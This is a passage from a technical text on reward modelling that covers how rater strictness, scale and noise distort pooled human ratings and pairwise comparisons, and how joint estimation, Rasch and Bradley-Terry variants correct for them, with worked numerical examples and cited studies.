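When each rater scores only one response, B ranks above A in the pooled ratings, even though either rater would have scored A higher. If both raters score both responses, the averages have the correct order and gap.

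In general, a response's average rating is its true value plus the average offset of the people who rated it, so the gap between A's and B's averages depends on whether both get the same mix of raters. If strict raters supply a share q_A of A's ratings and q_B of B's, and lenient raters supply the rest, the expected gap is 1 − 2(q_A − q_B). With shares of 70% and 30%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2. With 80% and 20%, it becomes −0.2, and B scores higher than A.

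Random assignment gives every response the same expected mix of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a least-squares fit converges to the average rating of each response, so the fitted reward converges to the true reward plus the average offset, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. But that result assumes unlimited data. If half the raters are strict, half are lenient, and each response gets one rating from a random rater, then a quarter of the time response A goes to a strict rater and response B to a lenient one, which lowers A's rating relative to B's.

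### Differences and centering within raters

The simplest fix is to use only the differences between scores that the same rater gave to responses to the same prompt. The rater's offset cancels, as it does in a comparison, but the difference also shows how far apart the rater scored the two responses, which a single choice does not. This works only if each rater scores at least two responses to a prompt and is equally strict with each. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that raters may change during an assessment and that a rating may depend on the work the rater judged just before.

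*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese, with three raters for every translation. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked how often one study confirmed all the significant differences that another had found. In the English-German data, this happened about twice as often when one rater judged all the translations of a document as when raters were assigned without restriction.

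They also tried giving each rater one translation from every system, possibly of different documents. This helped considerably, but generally less. This design balances out a rater's overall leniency, but an offset that varies by document, like aᵢ(x), cancels only if the rater scores every translation of that document.

Centering is a repair for data that developers have already collected. It subtracts each rater's average from all of that rater's scores. Standardizing also divides by the rater's standard deviation, which gives a z-score. To see what this does, suppose that a rater has the same offset aᵢ on every prompt and makes no random errors. Let mᵢ and sᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of the true values of the responses this rater judged. The rater's scores have mean aᵢ + bᵢmᵢ and standard deviation bᵢsᵢ, so the z-score of response y is

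(aᵢ + bᵢr(y) − aᵢ − bᵢmᵢ) / (bᵢsᵢ) = (r(y) − mᵢ) / sᵢ.

Standardizing removes a rater's offset and scale, but the standardized scores then depend on the mean and spread of the true values in that rater's batch. Standardizing is therefore exactly right if every rater's batch has the same mean and spread.

Centering each rater's scores misleads when some raters get worse responses than others. Suppose two raters have no offsets, so their raw scores are correct. One scores responses worth 2, 3 and 4, and the other scores responses worth 5, 6 and 7. Centering turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1, so the response worth 4 now ranks above the responses worth 5 and 6. A developer who sees only that one rater averages 3 and the other 6 can't tell whether the first is strict or received worse responses.

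In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) found this problem in the rankings of WMT, an annual machine translation competition that ranked systems by z-scores. In a small example with a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, the first 50 has a z-score of 0. Replacing the second 50 with a 0 raises that z-score to 0.39, and replacing it with 100 lowers it to −0.39.

Knowles then removed the human translations from the data for 2018 to 2020 and recomputed the rankings of the machine systems. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should not change. The order changed for 4 of 21 language pairs when raters judged isolated sentences, in batches that nearly always included all the systems. It changed for 18 of 25 when raters judged sentences within whole documents, in batches that often left out many systems. Many of the changes were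 small, such as two similar systems swapping ranks.

In the simulations by Riley and colleagues, z-scores made rankings more repeatable, especially when the assignment was uneven or split a document's translations among raters. The gain was usually modest when the assignment was well balanced, so they recommend z-scores only weakly. They measured whether studies agreed with one another, and they caution that a more stable ranking could still be biased.

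A shared calibration set would avoid the problem of unequal batches. Every rater would score the same responses, and developers would use each rater's mean and standard deviation on that set to adjust the rater's other scores. Knowles suggests this but notes that raters may behave differently when the rest of their work doesn't resemble the calibration set. Even small changes to the interface can matter, according to *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, which uses 2022 WMT data with several people's scores for the same translations.

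### Estimating raters and responses together

Another repair estimates all the offsets and all the true values at once. With sᵢ(y) for the score that rater i gives response y, the model is

sᵢ(y) = r(y) + aᵢ + random error,

and least squares finds the values and offsets that fit best. R. A. Fisher developed the method for crop trials, as MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) explain in *Calibration with confidence*. At the solution, each response's value is the average of its scores after subtracting the raters' offsets. Each rater's offset is the average amount by which that rater's scores exceed the estimated values. A rater with a poor batch doesn't look strict, provided that other raters also scored some of those responses.

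Suppose the strict and lenient raters from the earlier example both score a third response, C, whose true value is 3. The strict rater gives A a 4 and C a 2, and the lenient rater gives B a 5 and C a 4. Their scores for C show that the lenient rater's offset is 2 points higher. The strict rater puts A 2 points above C and the lenient rater puts B 1 point above C, so we can correctly infer that A is 1 point better than B. Simple averages still rank B first. Centering each rater's scores ranks A first, but by only 0.5 points.

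Without C, no calculation can recover the order of A and B. Scores of 4 and 5 fit true values of 5 and 4 with offsets of −1 and +1 just as well as true values of 4 and 5 with no offsets. MacKay and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from a constant added to all the values and subtracted from all the offsets, exactly when the network that links raters to the responses they scored is connected. Two raters need not share a response if a chain of other raters and responses links them. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that thin links make the estimates unstable.

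MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 raters scoring 3,000 items on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15 for both the true values and the offsets. With two raters per item, the mean error of simple averages was about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six raters per item with simple averages, but only two or three with joint estimation. Weighting each score by the rater's stated confidence cut the error by about another point. The simulation generated its scores from the additive model, so these are the gains when that model is correct.

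Reward models often need more overlap than this suggests. If raters' offsets vary freely from prompt to prompt, the network has to be connected within each prompt, and a rater who scores only one response to a prompt contributes nothing. Developers can instead assume that a rater's strictness stays the same across prompts, so overlap on one prompt helps correct scores on another. The translation results make that assumption doubtful, since assigning whole documents to one rater did better than balancing systems alone.

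### Unequal scales in ratings

Different scales cause no problems if every rater scores every response. The average score is then the average offset plus the average scale times r(y), so differences between average scores are correct up to one positive factor. Problems arise when raters with different scales score different responses, and taking differences within each rater's scores doesn't fix them.

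For example, suppose responses A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 2. A cautious rater with a scale of 0.5 scores A and C, and an emphatic rater with a scale of 2 scores B and C. The cautious rater puts A 1.5 points above C, and the emphatic rater puts B 4 points above C. Chaining these differences puts B ahead of A by 2.5 points, although A is worth 1 point more. Standardizing each rater's scores doesn't recover the order either, because each rater scored only two responses, so A and B both come out one standard deviation above their rater's mean.

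Joint estimation can include scales, but it then needs more responses scored by the same raters. One shared response is enough to compare two raters' offsets if their scales are equal. Comparing their scales directly requires two shared responses of different value. If the cautious rater scores those two responses 1 point apart and the emphatic rater scores them 4 points apart, the emphatic rater's scale is four times as large. With noisy scores, a reliable estimate requires many more shared responses.

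### Rater severity in psychometrics

On a scale from 1 to 7, a lenient rater can't add a point to a response that already deserves a 7. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, handle this by applying the offset to the log odds of a score. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in a form equivalent to

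log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ(y) − δ(q) − αᵢ − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that rater i gives response y a score of k on question q. The term θ(y) is the quality of the response, δ(q) measures how hard it is to score well on the question, and τₖ is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. The rater's severity, αᵢ, is an offset with the sign reversed.

Severity cancels within a rater here too. In the simplest case, there are only two scores, approve and reject, and the rater judges each response independently. The odds of approving A are then e^(θ(A) − δ(q) − αᵢ − τ), and the odds for B have the same form. If the rater approves exactly one of the two responses, the odds that it is A are the ratio of these two odds, e^(θ(A) − θ(B)). The probability that it is A is therefore σ(θ(A) − θ(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

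The standard Rasch model does not give each rater a separate scale. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* explains that generalized versions drop the assumption that all raters are equally consistent. Stricter followers of Rasch, however, do not adapt the model to the data. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as evidence about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured.

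Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a Rasch model to OpenAI's dataset of news summary ratings. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on four qualities. The Rasch model gave each rater a severity and a personal set of thresholds, to capture habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. By average raw score, T5 ranked above all the other language models. After the correction for rater differences, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries.

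Constant severity is unlikely to explain that change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's severity should largely cancel in comparisons between sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a combined version. Each fit leaves one constant undetermined, so comparing sources requires a further assumption, such as equal average severity in every fit. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

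### Differences that offsets and scales cannot capture

A labeler's offset must be the same for all the responses being compared. Suppose responses A and B are worth 5 and 4 under the shared reward r, B is 200 words longer, and one labeler adds a point for every 100 words. The length bonus adds 2 more points to B than to A, so this labeler values B more than A by 1 point. Comparing the responses does not cancel the bonus as it would cancel an offset, so the labeler has a different reward function. If offsets could depend on the response, the model would fit any labeler, because the difference between any labeler's reward and r would count as an offset.

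A negative scale reverses the labeler's ranking, which is how the two groups with opposite tastes differed in the earlier example. Requiring every bᵢ to be positive is therefore a strong condition, because all labelers must then rank the responses to a prompt identically, apart from noise.

Labelers can also be strict on some questions and not on others, which a single severity for each labeler cannot represent. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one Rasch model to nine language models' ratings of hateful comments and another to human ratings. The two fits ranked the comments similarly (rank correlation 0.92). But relative to their answers on milder questions, the language models were much more reluctant than people to say that a comment dehumanized its target or called for violence or genocide.

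### An offset and a slope for each clinician

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) estimated an offset and a slope for each annotator of MENTAT, a dataset of psychiatric decisions. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, they had eight clinicians rate five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and medical records, using a scale from 0 to 100. Often more than one answer was defensible. For every pair of answers, they counted the higher-rated one as preferred and left out ties. Converting ratings to comparisons removes each clinician's general leniency, but it also discards the size of the differences between ratings.

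Lamparth and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that clinician i prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(cᵢ + bᵢ[r(A) − r(B)]).

The slope bᵢ is the clinician's scale. The offset cᵢ is added to the gap between the two rewards, so it doesn't cancel. The term aᵢ(x) does cancel, because it is added to both rewards. When two answers are equally good, the clinician picks the one listed first with probability σ(cᵢ). If a pair is written both ways, the probability of preferring A to B and the probability of preferring B to A sum to 1 only when cᵢ is zero, so the meaning of the offset depends on how the data order each pair.

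All eight fitted offsets were positive. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to prefer one answer over all the others. Positive offsets would also appear if the data listed the preferred answer first in each pair, because raising cᵢ would then make every recorded choice more probable.

Lamparth and colleagues limited offsets to between −3 and 3 and slopes to between 0.5 and 2, with a penalty pulling them toward 0 and 1, respectively. They wanted to reduce noise only slightly because they consider most differences between clinicians legitimate, as some experts apply stricter criteria than others. Without limits, the fit could explain away contradictory judgments by giving a clinician extreme parameters. A slope near zero, for instance, would mean almost ignoring how that clinician ranked the answers. They report that removing the bounds did not significantly change the results.

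With a zero offset, the bounds on the slope keep the preference rate for a reward gap of 1 between 62% and 88%. The bounds also exclude negative slopes, so the model can't represent a clinician who consistently ranks answers in the opposite order from the other clinicians.

The final preference labels use only the shared rewards, without the clinicians' offsets and slopes. As a check, Lamparth and colleagues looked at where the labels ranked the answer each question's writer had considered best. It was always among the top three, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked it last on at least one question. They acknowledge that this measure is not ideal, and it is weak for questions written to have several plausible answers.

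## A shared ranking with different amounts of noise

Two labelers can agree on what every response is worth and still vote differently, because one reads closely and the other is rushed or knows little about the subject. The usual model of this situation keeps one reward function r for everyone and gives each labeler i a positive multiplier γᵢ:

Pᵢ(A preferred to B) = σ(γᵢ(r(A) − r(B))).

A smaller multiplier means a noisier labeler. If A is worth 1 more than B, a labeler with a multiplier of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.2 picks A 55% of the time.

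*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu et al., 2019) derives this formula from a model of how people judge. Each time labeler i looks at a response, they estimate its worth as r(A) + ε/γᵢ, where ε is a random error. They then pick the response with the higher estimate. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two errors is logistic, which gives the formula. Normally distributed errors give a similar S-shaped curve, and the resulting model is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

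Comparisons can't separate a labeler's noise from the labeler's scale. If labeler i has scale bᵢ, the multiplier γᵢ acts on the gap bᵢ(r(A) − r(B)), so the choice probabilities depend only on the product γᵢbᵢ. They stay the same if a labeler cares twice as much about every difference but reads less closely, so that γᵢ is halved. This ambiguity does little harm when labelers share a ranking, because their average reward has the same order and relative gaps whether they differ in scale or in noise.

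### One curve for every pair

Suppose that noise is unrelated to the pair, meaning that the labelers who judge one pair have the same mix of multipliers as the labelers who judge any other. Random assignment achieves this, provided that each labeler is equally noisy on all pairs. The pooled choice probability is then

P(A preferred to B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), where F(t) is the average of σ(γᵢt) over labelers.

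Every multiplier is positive, so each σ(γᵢt) increases with t, and so does their average. The pool therefore has a common link, a single increasing function F that maps the reward gap to the choice probability for every pair.

The argument also works for other kinds of noise. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) assume that labeler i follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability qᵢ and otherwise flips a coin. The common link is then q̄σ(t) + (1 − q̄)/2, where q̄ is the average of the qᵢ. With q̄ = 0.8, even a much worse response gets at least 10% of the votes, whereas in the multiplier model its share approaches zero as the gap grows.

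A common link F implies strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Then both reward gaps are nonnegative, and the gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

A common link also gives the right ranking when labelers compare all pairs equally often. If A is worth more than B, then F(r(A) − r(C)) is greater than F(r(B) − r(C)) for every alternative C, so A has the higher average win rate. The pooled fit ranks responses by that average, the Borda count, so it ranks A above B and meets the order standard even though it wrongly treats all labelers as equally noisy.

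*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls the common-link property linear stochastic transitivity and treats it as a special case of strong stochastic transitivity. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the strong form can hold without a common link. In their example, four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers always choose the more efficient car if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise tend to choose the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, so under a common link the gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to each would make the gap between cars 1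 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But the rates are 87.5% and 100%, because buyers always choose car 2 over car 4 for its fuel economy.

Ranking needs only the weaker property, strong stochastic transitivity. Under it, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every alternative, so ordering responses by average win rate agrees with the underlying order, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) finds that, when choice rates stay away from 0 and 1, assuming a particular curve reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

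### How noise distorts the gaps

An average of logistic curves with different multipliers isn't a logistic curve, so the pooled fit estimates the gaps incorrectly. In the table below, half the labelers are careful (multiplier 2) and half are careless (multiplier 0.2). The last column is the log odds of the pooled rate, which is the gap a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate from that pair alone.

| True gap | Careful labelers choose the better response | Careless labelers choose it | Pooled rate | Inferred gap |
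|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 76.4% | 1.17 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 1.53 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.69 |

When the true gap grows from 1 to 4, the inferred gap grows by a factor of only 1.8. Careful labelers are nearly unanimous at a gap of 1.5, so beyond that point only the careless labelers can change the pooled rate much, and their choices change slowly as the gap grows. The pooled fit multiplies very small gaps by about 1.1, the average multiplier, but for large gaps an extra point of reward adds less than 0.2 to the inferred gap. The pooled fit therefore gets the gaps nearly right, up to a common factor, if all the gaps in the data are small compared with the noise.

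The distortion is greatest between prompts. If the responses to one prompt differ by 1 and those to another differ by 4, no single penalty β can correct both inferred gaps.

Making several comparisons within a prompt reduces the distortion. For example, suppose four responses, A, B, D and C, are worth 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. If the same mix of labelers compares all six pairs equally often, the pooled fit gives rewards of about 2.25, 1.61, 0.81 and 0. Rescaled so that A is again worth 4, these become 4, 2.86, 1.44 and 0, which are close to the true values.

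### When some pairs are missing

With an incomplete comparison graph, even the order can be wrong. Suppose that labelers compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D. Half the votes on each pair come from careful labelers and half from careless ones, so the common link still holds. The true gaps are 4, 1.5 and 1.5, and the table gives the pooled rates and their log odds:

- A beats C 84.5% of the time, so r̂(A) − r̂(C) = 1.69.
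- D beats C 76.4% of the time, so r̂(D) − r̂(C) = 1.17.
- B beats D 76.4% of the time, so r̂(B) − r̂(D) = 1.17.

Adding the last two gives r̂(B) − r̂(C) = 2.34. The pooled fit therefore puts B above A by 0.65, although A is worth 1 more than B and would get 71.5% of the votes if labelers compared the two.

The three pairs form a chain with no loops, so the Bradley-Terry model reproduces all three rates exactly. No check of the pooled rates could therefore show that the ranking is wrong, and more votes on these pairs would only make it look more certain.

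The error arises because the data compare A with C directly but link B to C through two smaller gaps, and pooling labelers with different noise levels shrinks the estimate of one large gap more than the sum of two small ones. If all labelers had the same multiplier, every log odds would be that multiplier times the true gap, and any connected graph of comparisons would give the right order. Adding the missing comparison between A and B also corrects the order here. If it appears as often as each of the other three, the pooled fit puts A ahead of B by 0.62.

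### Leaving the link unspecified

Since the mistake comes from assuming a logistic curve, one remedy is to estimate the curve along with the rewards. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and then alternates between two steps. The first holds the rewards fixed, sorts the pairs by reward gap, and finds the increasing curve that best fits their win rates. Wherever a pair with a larger gap has a lower win rate than its neighbor, the method averages the two rates. The second step holds the curve fixed and adjusts the rewards.

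Neither step can make the fit worse, but the procedure may not reach the best solution, because adjusting the rewards is no longer a convex problem. The estimated curve can also have flat stretches, where responses with different rewards have the same predicted chance of winning. Yamasaki therefore ranks by the Borda count computed from the fitted curve, and the method tends to produce ties when the data are too sparse to determine an order. In experiments on football, baseball and tennis results, the method could improve both the predictions and the rankings.

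Leaving the link function unspecified would not recover the order of A and B from the three pairs in the chain. D beats C as often as B beats D, so under any link function those two gaps are equal and B is twice as far above C as D is. A's gap over C is larger than D's, but it could be more or less than twice as large, so A could be above or below B. The logistic assumption gives the wrong order in this case. A direct comparison of A and B would give the correct one.

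The rewards are only a means to a trained policy, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, skips them. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy gives the reward gap in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = β[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

The chance of choosing A over B is then an unknown function of this one quantity. Econometricians call this a single-index model. Kallus develops methods that learn the policy directly, without assuming a form for the function, and proves that they converge toward the best policy. Pooled votes with a common link function fit this setting.

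Other methods don't estimate the size of the gaps. Sun and colleagues assume only that labelers choose correctly more often when the gap is larger. They train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. When the other response in each comparison is chosen at random, this estimates the Borda count. The reinforcement learning algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses only which of two outcomes is preferred, which is easier to estimate than the size of the gap and doesn't depend on the link function.

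### Noise that depends on the pair

Noise can vary between pairs because different labelers judge them. If specialists judge medical answers and a general crowd judges the rest, multipliers will be larger on the medical pairs. Noise can also depend on the responses. One answer may be much worse than another because of an error that takes ten minutes to find, so nearly all labelers miss it and split their votes evenly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes pairs like this, where the difference is hard to find, from pairs where the responses are about equally good. The pooled fit assigns a small reward gap to both kinds of pair.

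*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives each pair its own multiplier. One reward can still represent the votes if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every loop, as in the earlier condition. When they do, one can give some response a reward of 0 and find every other reward by adding the log odds along a path from that response. All paths between the same two responses give the same total, because two paths with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum.

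If all pairs have the same multiplier, the log odds are proportional to the true gaps and pass this test. They generally fail it when the multipliers differ, and votes from LM Arena fail it by more than chance would explain.

When the condition fails, the pooled fit converges to a compromise, which *Attention Limited Reward Learning* works out for choice rates close to 50%. Near zero, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so matching each response's average win rate amounts to matching its average log odds. The fitted rewards are then the ones that minimize

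Σ ρ(A, B) × [ℓ(A, B) − (r̂(A) − r̂(B))]²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs, ℓ(A, B) is the observed log odds and ρ(A, B) is the pair's share of the data. In geometric terms, the fit is the projection of the observed log odds onto the sets of log odds that some reward could produce. It depends on which pairs developers chose to compare, and how often, as well as on what labelers value.

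The projection can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and labelers compare all three pairs equally often. For a small positive number ε, let the log odds be ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, which are the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1 multiplied by ε, ε/2 and 5ε.

Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. No reward can produce a nonzero sum, so the least-squares fit removes a third of it, 5ε/3, from each step:

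- The gap of A over B becomes ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3.
- The gap of B over C becomes 5ε − 5ε/3 = 10ε/3.
- The gap of C over A becomes −ε − 5ε/3 = −8ε/3.

With C at 0, A's fitted reward is 8ε/3 and B's is 10ε/3, so B ranks first. The reversal also occurs when win rates are well away from 50%. With ε = 0.4, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11.

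Equal sampling doesn't help because these rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least as often as B does. B has a high average win rate because labelers easily see that it is better than C. A is also better than C, but labelers find this harder to see. A method that used only the direction of each majority would rank all three correctly, but it would need several votes on each pair to find the majority.

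The example can also arise entirely from how labelers are assigned to pairs. With ε = 0.4, the multipliers are 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. The same rates would result if each pair had its own group of labelers, with careful people judging B against C and careless ones judging A against C. The assignment standard fails because swapping those two groups would put A first.

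If the multipliers can vary freely by pair, more votes don't determine the true gaps between rewards. With suitable multipliers, any rewards that agree with the direction of each majority fit the votes. For example, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 can produce the same three rates as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If labelers also have default tendencies that don't depend on the reward, such as favoring the response on the left, the votes don't even determine the order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that any rewards can then fit the data, so a larger neural network or a different statistical method can't solve the problem. Solving it requires other information, such as how long labelers take to decide, or assumptions about how the noise varies.

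### Estimating rewards and noise together

The most common assumption is that each labeler has one multiplier that stays the same on every pair. If the data record who cast each vote, developers can then estimate the multipliers and the rewards together by maximizing

Σₖ log σ(γᵢ₍ₖ₎(r(wₖ) − r(lₖ))),

where i(k) is the labeler who made comparison k, and wₖ and lₖ are the chosen and rejected responses. Jin and colleagues start with equal multipliers and alternate between improving the rewards and improving the multipliers. Each problem is convex on its own, but the two together are not, so Jin and colleagues can prove that the method approaches the true values only if it starts close enough to them.

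The estimated multipliers give careful labelers more influence. A vote by labeler i raises the reward of the chosen response in proportion to γᵢ(1 − σ(γᵢ × gap)), which is about γᵢ/2 for small gaps. The information in a vote grows with the square of the multiplier, so telling which of two nearly equal responses is better takes about 100 times as many votes from a labeler with a multiplier of 0.2 as from one with a multiplier of 2.

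Treating all votes alike can therefore be worse than discarding some. In the pool that is half careful and half careless, the careful half supplies 99% of the information about small gaps. If we know the multipliers and estimate such a gap from n votes, the best weights give a variance of about 2/n. Using only the careful labelers' votes is almost as good. Giving all votes equal weight and correcting for the average multiplier of 1.1 raises the variance to 3.3/n. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, that when multipliers differ and the model is otherwise correct, joint estimation is strictly more precise in large samples than a pooled fit.

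Jin and colleagues measured the gain in simulations with 20 items and nine labelers. They scored each ranking by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. When three labelers had a multiplier of 10 and six had 0.25, the pooled fit scored 0.71 and joint estimation scored 0.88 with a fifth of the possible votes. With four fifths of the votes, the scores were 0.88 and 0.96. When all nine labelers had a multiplier of 2.5, joint estimation did slightly worse than the pooled fit with few votes, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.82, because it had to estimate separate multipliers that were in fact equal.

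These simulations assigned pairs at random, so by the common-link result the pooled fit would also have found the right order with enough data, though joint estimation needed less. When the comparison graph is incomplete, joint estimation can correct an error in the pooled fit that more data would not fix. In the four-response example, the careful labelers' log odds are 8 for A over C, 3 for D over C and 3 for B over D. This puts A 8 above C and B 6 above C, so A ranks above B. The careless labelers' log odds are a tenth as large and imply the same ranking, so the reversal came only from mixing the two groups.

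*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to language models that judge other language models' answers. In its simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from joint estimation contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The pooled model's intervals contained them less often, and coverage fell further as the data grew because the intervals narrowed around biased scores. The simulations sampled all pairs and judges uniformly, so this bias affects the gaps between scores but not their order once there is enough data. Part of the bias may also be a harmless difference in overall scale.

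Aczel and colleagues use the coin-flip model for another kind of joint estimation. They repeatedly calculate the probability that each vote was a real judgment, then update the rewards and labeler qualities accordingly. Suppose a labeler flips a coin half the time. If the current rewards give the labeler's choice a 90% chance, the probability that the vote was a real judgment is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. If they give it a 10% chance, the probability is 17%, and the vote counts for much less. Without prior assumptions about the rewards and qualities, no round of updates lowers the likelihood, but Aczel and colleagues add such assumptions to stabilize the estimates.

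### What identifies the multipliers

Joint estimation works only if the data connect the labelers. When two labelers judge the same pair many times, the ratio of their log odds is the ratio of their multipliers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this in a theorem. The compared pairs must link all the responses, and shared pairs must link all the labelers, directly or through others. The two responses in each shared pair must also have unequal rewards, because a pair that both labelers split 50-50 gives no information about their relative noise. Under these conditions, the data determine the rewards and multipliers, apart from a constant added to all the rewards and a factor that multiplies the rewards and divides the multipliers.

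Shared pairs are sufficient to separate noise from reward, but not always necessary. If one labeler judges A against B and B against C, the sum of their log odds predicts their log odds for A against C. If another labeler judges only A against C, the ratio of that sum to the second labeler's log odds gives their relative noise. But if three groups each judge a different one of the three pairs, as in the assignment version of the earlier example, noise can't be separated from reward, even with a record of who cast each vote.

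Estimating how noisy a labeler is also requires many votes from that labeler. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates converge as a fixed set of judges makes more comparisons. That condition suits language models, which can judge indefinitely, and perhaps a small professional staff, but LM Arena's users cast fewer than three votes each on average. If a user's three votes all agree with the fitted rewards, the user's estimated multiplier would be unlimited, as if they never made mistakes, even though the agreement may be luck. With so few votes, any estimate must rely heavily on assumptions about typical labelers.

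One multiplier per labeler also can't correct for a flaw that every labeler tends to miss, or for a labeler who judges code more carefully than poetry. In both cases, the noise still depends on the pair being compared, even after adjusting for the labeler.

### Labelers who answer in reverse

Some labelers may consistently choose the worse response because they misread the instructions or want to sabotage the result. Jin and colleagues represent them with a negative multiplier. A labeler with a multiplier of −2 sees the difference in quality as clearly as a careful labeler with a multiplier of 2, but votes the other way. The model can still learn from these votes by reversing them.

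If multipliers can be negative, the votes don't determine the direction of the shared ranking. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of the multiplier and the reward gap, so reversing the sign of every reward and every multiplier leaves them unchanged. The same votes could come from a pool where one labeler in ten answers backward or one where nine in ten do. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every multiplier to be positive, which assumes that nobody answers backward.

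Hosseini and colleagues' method follows the majority of labelers. It starts with equal rewards for all items and equal weight for all labelers, so its first step is approximately an ordinary pooled fit. That step moves the rewards in the direction that most labelers favor, and the method then lowers or reverses the weight of labelers who disagree. In simulations with three reliable labelers and one reversed labeler, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs. When it started from large random rewards, it did so in only 36% of runs, because the initial rewards determined the labelers' weights. With one reliable labeler and three reversed ones, it failed in every run that started from equal rewards.

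The majority rule is reasonable for questions with a right answer, such as when Jin and colleagues asked workers which of two countries had more people. When the questions are about taste, a negative multiplier can misrepresent a labeler. In the earlier example, the model fits the two groups with opposite tastes perfectly, with multipliers of 1 and −1. If one group is larger, the method of Hosseini and colleagues will tend to produce that group's ranking and count each vote from the smaller group as evidence for the opposite of what the smaller group wants. Even a model that allows only positive multipliers may treat unusual tastes as noise and give them little weight.

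*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) separates noise from disagreement by splitting each judge's preferences into two components. One is a multiple of a consensus score that all judges share, as in the multiplier model. The other is a pattern of likes and dislikes that is unrelated to the consensus but that some judges may share. This distinguishes careless judges from those who follow the consensus weakly but vote consistently according to different tastes.

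## When labelers want different things and the average still comes out right

Labelers who differ only in offset, scale or noise still agree on which of two responses is better. But many labelers disagree because they want different things, for example a short answer or a thorough one. A single reward model then has to compromise between them, and the usual target is the average reward, r̄(A) for response A. The pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count instead, but in some populations the two rankings are the same.

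### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues argued for the average on the grounds that its ranking stays the same when we add a constant to one labeler's rewards, a change that doesn't show up in comparisons. Under some familiar alternatives, the ranking can change.

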